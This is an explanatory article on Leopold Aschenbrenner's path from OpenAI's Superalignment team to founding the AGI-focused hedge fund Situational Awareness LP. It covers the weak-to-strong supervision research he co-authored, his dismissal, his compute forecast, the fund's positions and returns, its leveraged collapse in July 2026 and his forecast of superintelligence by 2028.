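# Situational Awareness LP: Leopold Aschenbrenner's move from alignment research to AGI investing

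## From OpenAI's alignment team to an investment firm

Situational Awareness LP is a San Francisco hedge fund that invests on the expectation that artificial intelligence will match people at nearly all intellectual work within a few years and then surpass them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a German-born researcher then aged 22, founded it in 2024, soon after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed him from a team that worked on controlling very capable AI. The fund's assets peaked at $45 billion in July 2026, before it lost most of that sum, according to Son's CNBC report *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (2026).

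Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Aschenbrenner's test in 2024 was whether a system could do an AI researcher's job. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A hedge fund pools money from wealthy people and institutions. Its manager can do things that most ordinary funds can't, such as bet that a share will fall or borrow heavily to hold larger positions, which magnifies both gains and losses.

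### Grant-making and alignment research

Aschenbrenner came to AI from economics. He entered Columbia University at 15, graduated as valedictorian at 19, and as a student wrote a paper on economic growth and existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples humanity. After doing economic research at Oxford and elsewhere, he joined the FTX Future Fund in early 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded the foundation, and its team of four expected to give away billions of dollars for work on AI, biosecurity and similar causes. The foundation ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, a profile for Fortune magazine, Goldman (2025) found no evidence that anyone at the foundation knew the money was stolen. Aschenbrenner's own account of these years comes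 mostly from Dwarkesh Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview of more than four hours from June 2024, in which Patel introduces him as a friend. Aschenbrenner said he had known Bankman-Fried as an extreme risk-taker who disliked disagreement, but had not suspected fraud.

In 2023 he moved to OpenAI's new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Developers at the time steered their models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards those rated highly. The method depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they can no longer do so if a model writes a million lines of intricate code. The team's task was to find a method that would still work in such cases.

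Its best-known experiment tested the problem by analogy. Nobody had a superhuman model to supervise, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a weak model in the human's place. Aschenbrenner was one of the paper's ten primary authors. They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label fresh examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model on those flawed labels. Finally they trained a copy of the strong model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure, the "performance gap recovered", is a simple fraction:

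(strong model taught by weak model − weak model) ÷ (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on correct answers scores 80%, and the strong model trained on the weak model's labels scores 70%, the fraction is one half. The fraction would be zero if the strong model simply copied the weak model, including its errors.

The results varied widely by task. On 22 standard language datasets, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. The researchers also added a term to the training objective that rewarded the strong model for keeping its confident answers when they conflicted with the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.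 Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and the strong model recovered almost nothing when the supervisor was very small. On reward modeling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, the strong model usually recovered only about 10%. This result matters most for alignment because reward modeling is the step that brings human feedback into a chatbot's training. Burns and colleagues concluded that human supervision alone would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and they offered their fixes as proofs of concept.

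They also listed ways the analogy might make the method look better than it is. A future model may represent human judgment so well that it imitates human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's. Today's models have also been trained on a great deal of human-level work, whereas no one has written superhuman work for them to train on. In later research with smaller, openly available models, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) traced much of the gain to the teacher and student models having complementary knowledge.

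### The dismissal

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information. He disputes that what he did was a leak and that it was the whole reason he was fired.

By Aschenbrenner's account to Patel, the events that led to his firing began with an internal memo he wrote in 2023. In it he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft of its models and research secrets. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Management was unhappy, and HR formally warned him. In spring 2024 a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AGI, security and government involvement, and about his loyalty to the company. OpenAI then searched his files and found a document of ideas about preparing for AGI that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He says such sharing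 was normal at OpenAI and that he had removed a sensitive reference first. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–28, which he says matched a four-year horizon the company had already announced. The company also accused him of not being forthcoming during the investigation and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the earlier warning over the memo.

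Goldman reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the security concerns Aschenbrenner raised "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its security and his departure. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* summarizes what both sides agree on, which is that he sought outside comments on a safety document and OpenAI regarded this as leaking sensitive information.

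Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he shared the document. They disagree about whether it was confidential and whether the memo was the deciding factor in his firing. His recollection of a conversation and the company's brief denial are not enough to settle the second question. His own account also allows for simpler explanations. He had pressed management on several matters, declined to sign the staff letter circulated during the November 2023 boardroom crisis, and, he conceded, not always been diplomatic. He told Patel it would have been reasonable for the company to say that it no longer trusted him to follow its line. He turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because accepting it meant signing a non-disclosure agreement. Within weeks, Sutskever and Leike had also left, and the Superalignment team had dissolved.

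### The forecast

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays of about 165 pages. It includes chapters on alignment and on competition with China, but an investor would look first at the forecast, which is a chain of steps.

It begins with two trends, which he set out in the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. The computing power used to train leading AI systems had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold (a full order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Better algorithms, which reach the same performance with less computing, added about another half an order of magnitude a year. Together, the two trends make "effective compute" grow about tenfold a year. It had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He expected another three to six in the four years to the end of 2027, with a best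 guess of about five, a factor of 100,000. His best guess is higher than the two trends alone would give because he thought spending on computers might well grow faster than the trend.

He then added "unhobbling", his term for removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred words, which he likened to a person thinking for a few minutes. A model that could keep going for millions of words would do the equivalent of several months' work. A chatbot that could do this and operate a computer would become something like a remote employee.

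Aschenbrenner's argument that a factor of 100,000 would lead to AGI rests on a comparison with schoolchildren. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and reasoned that another jump of that size should yield a system that could do an AI researcher's work, which he considered "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Although the growth in computing is a measured trend, the school ages are an impression, and he admitted that the comparison was "difficult and flawed". He thought a shortage of data was the most likely thing to prove him wrong, because developers were running out of internet text to train on and progress might stall if no one found a substitute.

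Next, the AI researchers would work on AI itself. Hundreds of millions of copies could make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year or less and take the field from AGI to superintelligence. Patel doubted this, saying that the world has perhaps a hundred times as many researchers as a century ago, yet science does not move a hundred times faster. He added that a million AI workers would be very hard to manage. Aschenbrenner answered that discoveries get harder as they accumulate, so keeping up the same pace takes ever more effort, but a sudden large increase in effort would still speed up research. He said software copies would also need no hiring or training. He granted that the first automated engineers might only double the speed of research, with full automation following a year or two later.

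The last step is physical. Larger models need larger clusters, the warehouses of linked chips on which developers train them, and Aschenbrenner gave Patel a rough schedule for the largest one:

| Year | Power | Cost | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | about 10 megawatts | about $500 million | about 25,000 Nvidia A100s |
| 2024 | 100 megawatts | billions | equivalent of 100,000 of the newer H100s |
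| 2026 | 1 gigawatt | tens of billions | 1 million H100s |
| 2028 | 10 gigawatts | hundreds of billions | 10 million H100s |
| 2030 | 100 gigawatts | $1 trillion | 100 million H100s |

The 2030 cluster alone would use more than a fifth of US electricity production, which had barely grown for decades. Aschenbrenner thought AI revenue of $100 billion a year would be needed to keep the spending going. For example, he imagined a third of Microsoft Office's 300 million subscribers buying a $100-a-month AI add-on.

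Companies will order chips, memory and power stations for as long as they expect AI to be profitable, so investors in their suppliers can make money well before anyone knows whether the AGI forecast was right. But if the buyers became less optimistic, those suppliers could suffer even if AGI were on schedule.

### Why a fund

Aschenbrenner's first reason was that the market had missed all this. "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI," he wrote on the page of his personal site that announces *Situational Awareness*. If he was right, prices would move when other investors came to agree, and he told Patel that "if AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." Patel raised the economist's objection that markets are supposed to be efficient, and asked why analysts who ignored the trend had not gone broke. Aschenbrenner replied that he used to believe in efficient markets,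 but that small groups sometimes see things early, as did the people who took Covid seriously in early 2020 and bet against the stock market. One such success is weak evidence for a general rule, and he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

His second reason was that he expected the decade after AGI to be wild. He thought "capital will really matter" then, while his own intelligence might be worth little once machines could match it. A friend had joked that the firm was a perfect hedge for him, because he would either have turned his talents into money before AGI arrived or, without AGI, still be young and clever.

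He also wanted independence. He said that most people who understood AI worked at the laboratories and could not speak freely. An investment firm, in his view, could serve as a "brain trust" that informed the public and advised important people. Patel brought up a hedge fund run by the investor Peter Thiel, which a book had described as a think tank inside a hedge fund. Aschenbrenner remarked that Thiel's fund "blew up" because it was too theoretical, then said he would try to build a think tank of that kind.

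He had thought about that danger, saying "Not blowing up is task number one and two." Much of the risk lay in timing. Nvidia had been the obvious purchase because AI made up so much of its business. He expected the gains to spread next to other chipmakers, memory and electricity companies, and later to giants such as Google. Eventually, he thought, explosive growth would raise interest rates and lower share prices, and at that point he wanted to be betting against bonds. The fund would have to survive a bad year or a few wrong calls before then.

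The firm bought mainly publicly traded shares, though an early press report, reproduced on an online forum in *Caruso's Quick takes*, described it as backing startups. One investor told Goldman that he had asked Aschenbrenner about this choice because venture capital seemed more natural. By the investor's account, Aschenbrenner replied that AGI would affect the whole economy, so only the most liquid markets would let him take full advantage of it.

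### Backers and founding dates

The fund's first backers were Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Aschenbrenner hired Carl Shulman, a forecaster well known among AI safety researchers, as director of research. Shulman had worked at Clarium Capital, one of Peter Thiel's funds. The starting capital is less certain. Valyu's *Situationally Unaware* (2026), a newsletter from a company that sells research software, puts it at about $225 million, but one passage attributes the money to the Collisons and another to all four backers plus Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor.

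Published founding dates range from May to November 2024, mostly because they refer to different events. Valyu dates the legal formation to May 6, within weeks of the dismissal. Aschenbrenner announced the firm in the June interview, and Axios (2024) called him its founder later that month in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. Son dates the launch to July, which matches no known filing. Kyars (2026) notes in *Situational Awareness LP*, a study of the firm's paperwork, that the firm's website gives September. On September 23, the firm's main US fund filed its first Form D, the notice a private fund sends to the Securities and Exchange Commission when it raises money. A week later, the program for a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) listed Aschenbrenner as founder of Situational Awareness LP.

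The first sale to investors was on November 1, according to a later amendment that Kyars cites, and this is the best estimate of when investing began. A December 2025 filing by Situational Awareness Partners LP (2025), the entity that holds the investors' money, confirms only the year. Goldman reports that the firm's quick start led some former colleagues to suspect that Aschenbrenner had prepared for it while still at OpenAI. None of these dates falls before his dismissal, but he could have made plans earlier without filing anything. The firm's *Form 13F-HR* (2025), the quarterly disclosure of US stock holdings that larger managers must make, covers its positions on December 31, 2024, two months after the first sale.

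## What the fund bought and how fast it grew, 2024 to June 2026

The fund's first filing listed shares in six companies, worth a total of $254.8 million. The largest holding was Marvell, which designs chips for data centers. Of the other five, Vistra, Constellation and Talen own power stations, and Vertiv and Modine make cooling equipment. None of the six develops AI models. Kyars describes the portfolio as a view on "AI bottlenecks".

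That view follows from the essay's forecast. If developers want several times more computing every year, they will run short of whatever takes longest to build, and companies that already have it can charge more. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's review of the essay's predictions, notes that the essay expected electricity, rather than chips, to hold back American data centers. The essay also expected gas from the Marcellus shale in the Appalachians to power them. The fund invested in suppliers of this kind. It also took short positions, selling borrowed shares to bet against industries that might lag behind, according to Goldman (2026) in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*.

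### Electricity, data centers and memory

The fund began with companies that sell electricity to the grid. By March 2025 it had added EQT, a gas producer in the Marcellus region. Over the rest of that year it sold the power companies Talen, Constellation and Vistra, and by December its main electricity holding was Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells generate power at the data center itself. The value of the Bloom holding rose from $44 million in September 2025 to $876 million at the end of December. In the following quarter the fund sold more than a third of its Bloom shares, but the price rose enough that the remaining shares were worth slightly more than the whole holding had been in December.

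Its data center investments included CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and a group of bitcoin miners. Miners run warehouses full of computers that use a lot of electricity, so they already owned large sites with grid connections, and many were converting these sites to house AI chips. According to Goldman, investors were starting to value these companies more for their access to electricity than for the bitcoin they could produce. In March 2026, IREN, Core Scientific, Applied Digital, Riot and CleanSpark together made up over a third of the value of the fund's disclosed shares. The March filing did not list Nebius, another company that rents out AI computing, but Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, names it among the fund's main holdings in July.

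The fund owned more than 5% of Core Scientific and had to file separate notices about its trading, so its purchases of the company's shares are unusually well documented. On August 19, 2025, it disclosed a 5.8% stake that had cost $213 million. It sold 1.6 million shares the next day, started buying again on September 9, and held 9.4% by October 14. It bought about 8.6 million of its 28.8 million shares in the first two weeks of October. Without the notices, outsiders would have learned of those purchases only from the quarterly filing in February.

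Memory was the third shortage. Sandisk makes flash memory, which stores data in AI data centers. The fund owned $13 million of its shares in September 2025, $250 million in December and $724 million in March 2026. It bought heavily in the last months of 2025, but most of the increase after December came from a higher share price, since the number of shares it held rose only 8%. SK Hynix, the South Korean maker of memory chips for AI systems, was a larger success. The fund bought it in late 2024, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. In his November 2026 letter to investors, Aschenbrenner put the purchase price at about 180,000 won a share and the later peak at 2.9 million, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *"AI股神"167页投资信引爆硅谷* (2026). He argued that AI agents, and models that reason at length before answering,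 would need more memory than the industry could supply.

At the end of 2025, the fund had $479 million in Lumentum, which makes optical parts for data centers. Three months later, it had nothing invested in the company.

Much less is known about its bets against companies that AI might displace. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarizes a technology talk show, also describes the fund as shorting industries open to disruption. The only such bet visible in the December 2025 and March 2026 filings is a small position against Infosys, an Indian company that writes and maintains software for other businesses. That position covered $8.9 million of shares at the end of 2025. Managers don't have to list short positions in these filings, so the fund may have had far larger ones in software firms.

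### What a 13F total measures

A manager that controls at least $100 million of the securities the rule covers must file a 13F within 45 days after the end of each quarter, according to SKRC (2026), a law firm's compliance calendar. The form covers mainly US-listed shares and certain options on them. It leaves out short positions, most foreign-listed shares, stakes in private companies, cash and borrowing. The fund's SK Hynix holding therefore never appeared in its filings.

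Options make the totals harder to interpret. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and gains value when the share price rises. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, and gains value when the share price falls. Managers report both at notional value, the market value of the shares the option covers, which is usually far more than the option cost. For example, a manager who pays $5 million for puts on a million shares trading at $100 each reports $100 million, though the fund can lose no more than $5 million on them.

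The fund's calls on Intel covered the same 20,237,400 shares in every filing from March to December 2025, but their reported value rose from $460 million to $747 million because Intel's share price went up. The filings don't include the price the fund paid for the calls or the price at which it could buy the shares, so its profit is unknown. Manuel (2026), in *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F*, interprets the calls as a bet on Intel's recovery. By March 2026 the fund had closed that position and held puts on Intel instead.

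| Quarter ending | 13F total | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $254.8 million | – |
| March 2025 | $1.01 billion | +295% |
| June 2025 | $2.12 billion | +111% |
| September 2025 | $4.14 billion | +95% |
| December 2025 | $5.52 billion | +33% |
| March 2026 | $13.68 billion | +148% |
| June 2026 | $20.24 billion | +48% |

These totals can be higher or lower than the fund's actual assets. In mid-2025 the fund managed about $1.5 billion but reported $2.12 billion, nearly half of it in options. At the end of that year the 13F total was $5.52 billion, while a separate mandatory filing for investment advisers, dated March 2026, showed gross assets of $9.28 billion. The June 2026 filing was out of date before it was due in mid-August, because the fund had sold most of its public portfolio in July.

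### The puts of March 2026

The filing for March 31, 2026, drew more attention than any before it. The reported total had more than doubled in three months, and most of it was in puts:

| Type of holding | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Shares | $3.86 billion |
| Calls | $1.36 billion |
| Puts on chip companies and a chip fund | $7.36 billion |
| Puts on Oracle, Corning and Infosys | $1.10 billion |

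More than $1 billion of the $8.46 billion of puts was on Oracle, which sells software and cloud computing, although press reports often described the whole amount as a position on chips. The largest item was $2.04 billion of puts on an exchange-traded fund that holds chip shares, followed by $1.57 billion on Nvidia.

Without the puts, the total was about $5.2 billion, slightly less than in December. The new puts were larger than the quarter's entire increase, so Manuel can't be right that about a third of the growth came from new investor money and the rest from rising prices.

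Many people took the puts as a prediction that chip shares would fall. "He may have just called the top," wrote Josh Kale, an analyst on X, in a post quoted in Inabinet's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's 'Situational Awareness' Files 13F Quarterly Investment Disclosure* (2026). Hedge Fund Alpha's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) called the position a bet against AI chips. For some of these companies, the filing showed little to offset the puts. The fund owned less than half a million dollars of Nvidia shares, for example. Someone who expected chip shares to fall could still expect AI to advance quickly, if Nvidia's share price already reflected that success and those of power companies and data centers did not yet.

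Manuel prefers to see the puts as "crash insurance". Bloom, CoreWeave, the miners and SK Hynix would probably all fall if investors lost confidence in AI spending. Puts on the big chip companies would gain value at the same time, which would let the fund keep its other holdings through a bad period. The fund had done something similar in September 2025, when it held $192 million of puts on CoreWeave alongside $880 million of CoreWeave shares and calls. Those puts make little sense as a bet against the company. In March 2026 the fund also held both puts and calls on Micron and on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, a combination that can pay off after a large move in either direction.

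Nobody can settle the matter from the filing, because it doesn't say what each put cost, when it expired or at what share price it would start to pay. A put that pays only if Nvidia loses 40% of its value is cheap protection against a disaster, while one that pays as soon as the share price drops is closer to a bet against the company. Outsiders would also need to see the fund's foreign shares, short positions and other private contracts to know whether it would gain or lose overall when chip shares fell.

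The filing also lists positions on a single day, March 31. Inabinet points out that many of the chip shares rallied sharply after that, so the puts may have lost much of their value by the time the filing was public. Even so, the fund more than tripled its investors' money in the first five months of 2026. Those returns make it hard to believe that the fund as a whole was betting against AI, whatever the puts were for.

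### Returns

The 13F totals rise when investors add money or the manager buys more options. Returns measure the growth of money already in the fund. Returns don't appear in any public filing, so the figures come from the fund's letters and from people who spoke to journalists.

TBPN Digest reports that the fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025. It had lost money early that year, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap AI model and investors sold chip shares. Hedgeweek, relaying the Journal's unnamed sources, puts the fund's 2025 return at roughly 200%, which means it about doubled in the second half. The same sources put the gain at about 270% for January to May 2026 and over 1,000% since launch. These figures are consistent, since a 200% gain followed by a 270% gain turns $1 into about $11.

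The fund returned 439% in the first half of 2026. This is consistent with the November letter, which Dina (2026) describes in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. The letter reported a 65% loss in the third quarter and an 88.5% gain for the nine months to September. A dollar invested in January was therefore worth about $1.89 at the end of September, so it must have been worth about $5.39 at the end of June, before the 65% loss.

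If the figure for May is also right, the fund gained about 45% in June. Ordinary shares rarely rise that much in a month, but the fund was heavily leveraged by July, having borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of its own, according to a Journal report cited by Fortune (2026).

Investors had supplied only a small part of the money Situational Awareness managed by June 2026. The main US fund had raised $998 million from 65 investors by September 2025 and $1.76 billion from 93 by March 2026. In June, Hedgeweek reported assets of more than $20 billion. By then Jane Street, a trading firm that seldom gives its money to outside managers, had also invested.

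The fund's disclosures had also begun to move share prices. T1 Energy, a solar and battery manufacturer, rose more than 20% in one day in May after investors learned that the fund owned shares in it. Autopilot, a trading platform, let users automatically copy the fund's disclosed holdings. Those holdings were at least six weeks out of date and excluded the fund's foreign shares, short positions and largest private investment.

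### The stake in Anthropic

That investment was in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of OpenAI's main rivals. The fund took part in Anthropic's February 2025 funding round, which valued the company at $61.5 billion. It has made other private investments, including in the AI chip startup MatX and the cloud-computing provider Fluidstack, both alongside Jane Street. None of the others that are publicly known is as important as the Anthropic investment.

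In March 2026 Goldman wrote that the fund was betting on electricity and computing capacity rather than primarily on the companies building AI models, and the public filings supported that description. But three months later, one of the Journal's sources said Anthropic made up about 20% of the portfolio. On assets of just over $20 billion, that would be a little more than $4 billion, which is close to the $5 billion that Augment reports for July. The fund had therefore made a very large bet on an AI developer that did not appear in its 13Fs.

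According to ifeng, Aschenbrenner said in the November letter that the investment had risen about 14.8-fold. If the stake was worth $5 billion, this suggests it originally cost about $340 million. The estimate is rough because the two figures are four months apart and the fund may have bought more shares in later rounds. If Anthropic's valuation rose between July and November, the original cost was higher. Augment reports that the fund had borrowed against its publicly traded shares but not against its Anthropic stake.

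## The forced sale of July 2026 and the rebuilding since

The loans against its public shares nearly ended the fund in July 2026. For example, a fund that has $100 of its own capital and borrows $300 can hold $400 of shares, which makes it four times leveraged. A 25% rise in the shares doubles its capital, but a 25% fall leaves it with none, because the shares are then worth only the $300 it owes.

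Lenders step in well before that point. Suppose a lender requires a fund's own capital to equal at least 20% of its positions. After a 10% fall, the positions are worth $360 and the fund's own capital is $60, less than 17% of that. The lender makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. A fund with no spare cash must then sell $60 of shares in a falling market to get back to 20%. If it owns a large part of a company, its selling can push the price down further and trigger another margin call.

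### The crash and the sale to Citadel

In July, investors turned against the companies that supply AI data centers. They worried about the industry's huge spending and about higher borrowing costs, as Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy reported in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (2026). By July 30, Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave had each fallen more than 35% that month, according to Faber's *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (2026).

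The fund's short positions should have reduced its losses, but Aschenbrenner acknowledged in his November letter that these hedges failed, according to a long summary by the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech. The fund had shorted Micron to offset the risk on SK Hynix and on Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory. Micron fell much less than the other two, so the gain covered only part of the loss. The fund had also shorted software and IT outsourcing companies, whose shares rose 30% to 50%, so it lost money on these shorts as well as on its long positions. Any puts it still held from those disclosed in the spring were not enough to save it.

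The fund's prime brokers, the banks that lent to it and held its positions, wanted more cash. They included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. News of the fund's trouble spread and led to more selling. The fund offered to sell stakes in private companies, including Anthropic, and Faber's sources said buyers were interested. The brokers were also trying to find buyers for a package of the fund's long and short positions before markets opened on Thursday, July 30.

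The buyer was Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm. When rumors reached Wall Street, Griffin gathered senior staff to study the fund's positions and then contacted Aschenbrenner, according to CTech's *25-year-old AI investor’s $16 billion bet hits a brutal reality check*, which draws on Reuters. Citadel reportedly got a discount of about 10%, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ's *美监管机构传唤华尔街大行 调查暴亏的AI对冲基金Situational Awareness* (2026). Shares in the fund's portfolio rose that Thursday after news of the sale came out. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026) puts the rebound at 15% to 29%. Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors, "We let you down."

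In August the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sent subpoenas to banks that had dealt with the fund. Dina (2026), in *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money*, names them as Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. JRJ reports that the SEC wanted details of the fund's trades and its communications with lenders. Fortune's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026) notes that such an inquiry doesn't mean the SEC suspects the firms involved, and that it can end without enforcement action. The fund promised to cooperate. Huxiu reported on November 29 that the inquiry was still at an early stage and that nobody had been accused of wrongdoing.

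### How much the fund lost

Reports of the fund's size before the crash range from just over $20 billion to $45 billion. The lower figures probably cover only investors' own money, while the higher ones include borrowed money. Tencent Tech puts net assets at a little over $4 billion at the start of 2026. The fund then grew 5.39-fold in six months, which gives about $22 billion plus whatever new investors added. That is close to the $24 billion Faber reported. Tencent Tech also reports that the fund held long positions worth about 1.6 times its capital. If its capital was $24 billion to $28 billion, those positions were worth $38 billion to $45 billion, which matches both Tencent Tech's figure of nearly $40 billion for the end of June and Son's July peak of $45 billion.

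If so, part of the drop from $45 billion to the roughly $10 billion that remained was repaid debt. Varun (2026), in the blog post *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, puts the loss at around $35 billion and ranks it as the largest trading loss in history. A 67% loss on $24 billion to $28 billion would be $16 billion to $19 billion.

Press reports put the leverage as high as 400%, but Tencent Tech gives lower figures that fit the outcome better: $1.60 of long positions and $1 of short positions for each dollar of capital. A fund with long positions worth four times its capital would have had nothing left after its main holdings fell by 35%. At Tencent Tech's ratios, a 30% fall in the long positions and a 20% rise in the shorted shares would have cost the fund 68 cents of each dollar of capital, almost exactly the July loss. The 400% may describe only the public part of the portfolio, or the fund's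 state late in the month, since leverage rises as capital shrinks.

Accounts also differ on whether Citadel bought all or most of the public portfolio. Zuckerman and colleagues report that it bought only the part the fund had financed with borrowed money, so the fund kept some shares. The price is less clear. Huxiu values the positions sold at about $16 billion. But according to JRJ, Citadel told its investors in August that it had sold more than 80% of the portfolio in nearly 100 block trades worth over $4 billion, which suggests it paid closer to $5 billion. The $16 billion may be the value before July's losses.

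Sources also disagree about what the 67% loss in July covers. Dina and Tencent Tech apply it to the whole fund, while CTech, citing Reuters, applies it to the public shares alone. The quarterly result fits the first account better. A fund that lost 67% in July and 65% over the quarter must have gained about 6% in August and September, which is plausible after it had sold most of its shares. Public positions made up about two-thirds of the fund's holdings before the sale, so a 67% loss on those alone would have reduced the fund by about 45% in July. The fund would then have had to lose another 36% of what remained by the end of September, and nobody has reported a second loss of that size.

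### Who is still ahead

Varun lists returns of 33% and 56% for the last two quarters of 2025. Together with the figures for other periods, they show how much the date of joining matters:

| Date | $100 invested at the start of 2025 | $100 invested at the start of 2026 | $100 invested on July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | $147 | – | – |
| End of December 2025 | about $305 | $100 | – |
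| End of June 2026 | about $1,640 | $539 | $100 |
| End of September 2026 | about $575 | $189 | $35 |

The middle column shows how the fund could lose 65% in a quarter and still be up 88.5% for the year.

An investor who joined on July 1 needs a gain of 186% to break even. One who joined at the end of May, when the fund was up about 270% for the year, had roughly half the money left in September. The published return measures the gain on money invested on January 1 and ignores how much was invested later. If one person invested $100 on January 1 and another invested $500 on July 1, they would together have $364 of their $600 by September, a loss of 39%, while the fund reports a gain of 88.5%.

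As a group, the investors are probably still well ahead. The main US fund had raised $1.76 billion by March, and the firm managed more than $10 billion in November. But the amount invested between March and July, when prices were highest, is not public.

### Rebuilding without loans

After the sale, Aschenbrenner took full responsibility and said the firm would keep trading public shares, but without bank loans. It resumed trading in September. Its 13F filing listed $1.58 billion in holdings on September 30, down from $20.24 billion in June. The largest was a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. Holdings in CleanSpark, IREN, Bitdeer and Fermi totaled about $90 million. The fund also held call options on Nebius, Sandisk, Bloom Energy and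 a fund of memory companies, which probably made up much of the rest.

Buying call options is somewhat like borrowing to buy shares, because a small outlay gives the buyer the gains on a much larger number of shares, but no lender can make a margin call on the options.

AI shares fell again in October. SharonAI lost 58%, IREN 41% and Nebius 35%. If the fund kept all its SharonAI shares, it lost about $255 million on them that month, or about 2.5% of a $10 billion fund. It is not known whether the fund kept them. The published returns stop at September 30, and the next 13F, due in mid-February 2027, will list only what the fund held at the end of December.

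Anthropic matters far more to the fund's current value. In mid-November most of the fund's money was in private companies. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that, by the letter's figures, the portfolio was about 70% public and 30% private after Anthropic's initial public offering. The listing probably accounts for most of that change, because it turned a private stake into a public one. Aschenbrenner wrote that the fund might reduce its exposure to Anthropic, though he still thought highly of the company at its offering price.

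Aschenbrenner's new risk rules are meant to ensure the fund survives however prices move: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." The fund has stopped short selling and borrowing from prime brokers, and it has made risk control a separate function, Tencent Tech reports. It has hired a chief compliance officer, is looking for a chief risk officer and is closed to new money for now. The fund now has about 30 staff, up from the eight it disclosed in June.

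These limits may be temporary. According to Dina, Aschenbrenner wrote in the letter that short selling will eventually return and that the fund may also take on loans again, though smaller ones than before. He had already discussed a relaunch with prime brokers and investors, including new loans and a possible fundraising in 2027, according to a Financial Times report cited in Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The prime brokers included Jefferies, which had earlier turned the fund away over concerns about its hedging. JPMorgan has withdrawn its lending. Neither plan is final, and whether the fund keeps its promise of "never" will depend on how much it borrows and what it has to do when a hedge fails.

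### Superintelligence in 2028

After the loss, Aschenbrenner remained as confident about AI progress as before, and in the 167-page letter he forecasts "full-on superintelligence in 2028". He starts from the same tenfold yearly growth in effective compute as in his 2024 essay. He now also argues that AI already does a good part of the work on better algorithms, which supply about half of that growth.

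Most of his evidence comes from the leading developers. At Anthropic, AI agents work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works. At OpenAI's research organization, they do about eight days of work for every day a human works, up from 0.7 in May 2025. METR, an independent evaluator, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that by October 2026 the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research, Tencent Tech reports.

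Aschenbrenner concludes that algorithms now improve two to three times as fast as they used to. Hardware, which supplies the other half of the growth, has not sped up, so overall progress is 1.5 to 2 times as fast. His fund's model then has the help from AI compounding through 2027. That one year brings between two and six years of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three. The ifeng report gives the dates:

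| Date | What Aschenbrenner expects |
|---|---|
| June 2027 | Claude fully automates half of Anthropic's research and development |
| November 2027 | The share reaches 95% |
| End of 2027 | Automated AI researchers surpass human ones |
| 2028 | Full superintelligence |

From 2028 he also expects AI to design chips and robots to build data centers, which would speed up the growth of hardware too.

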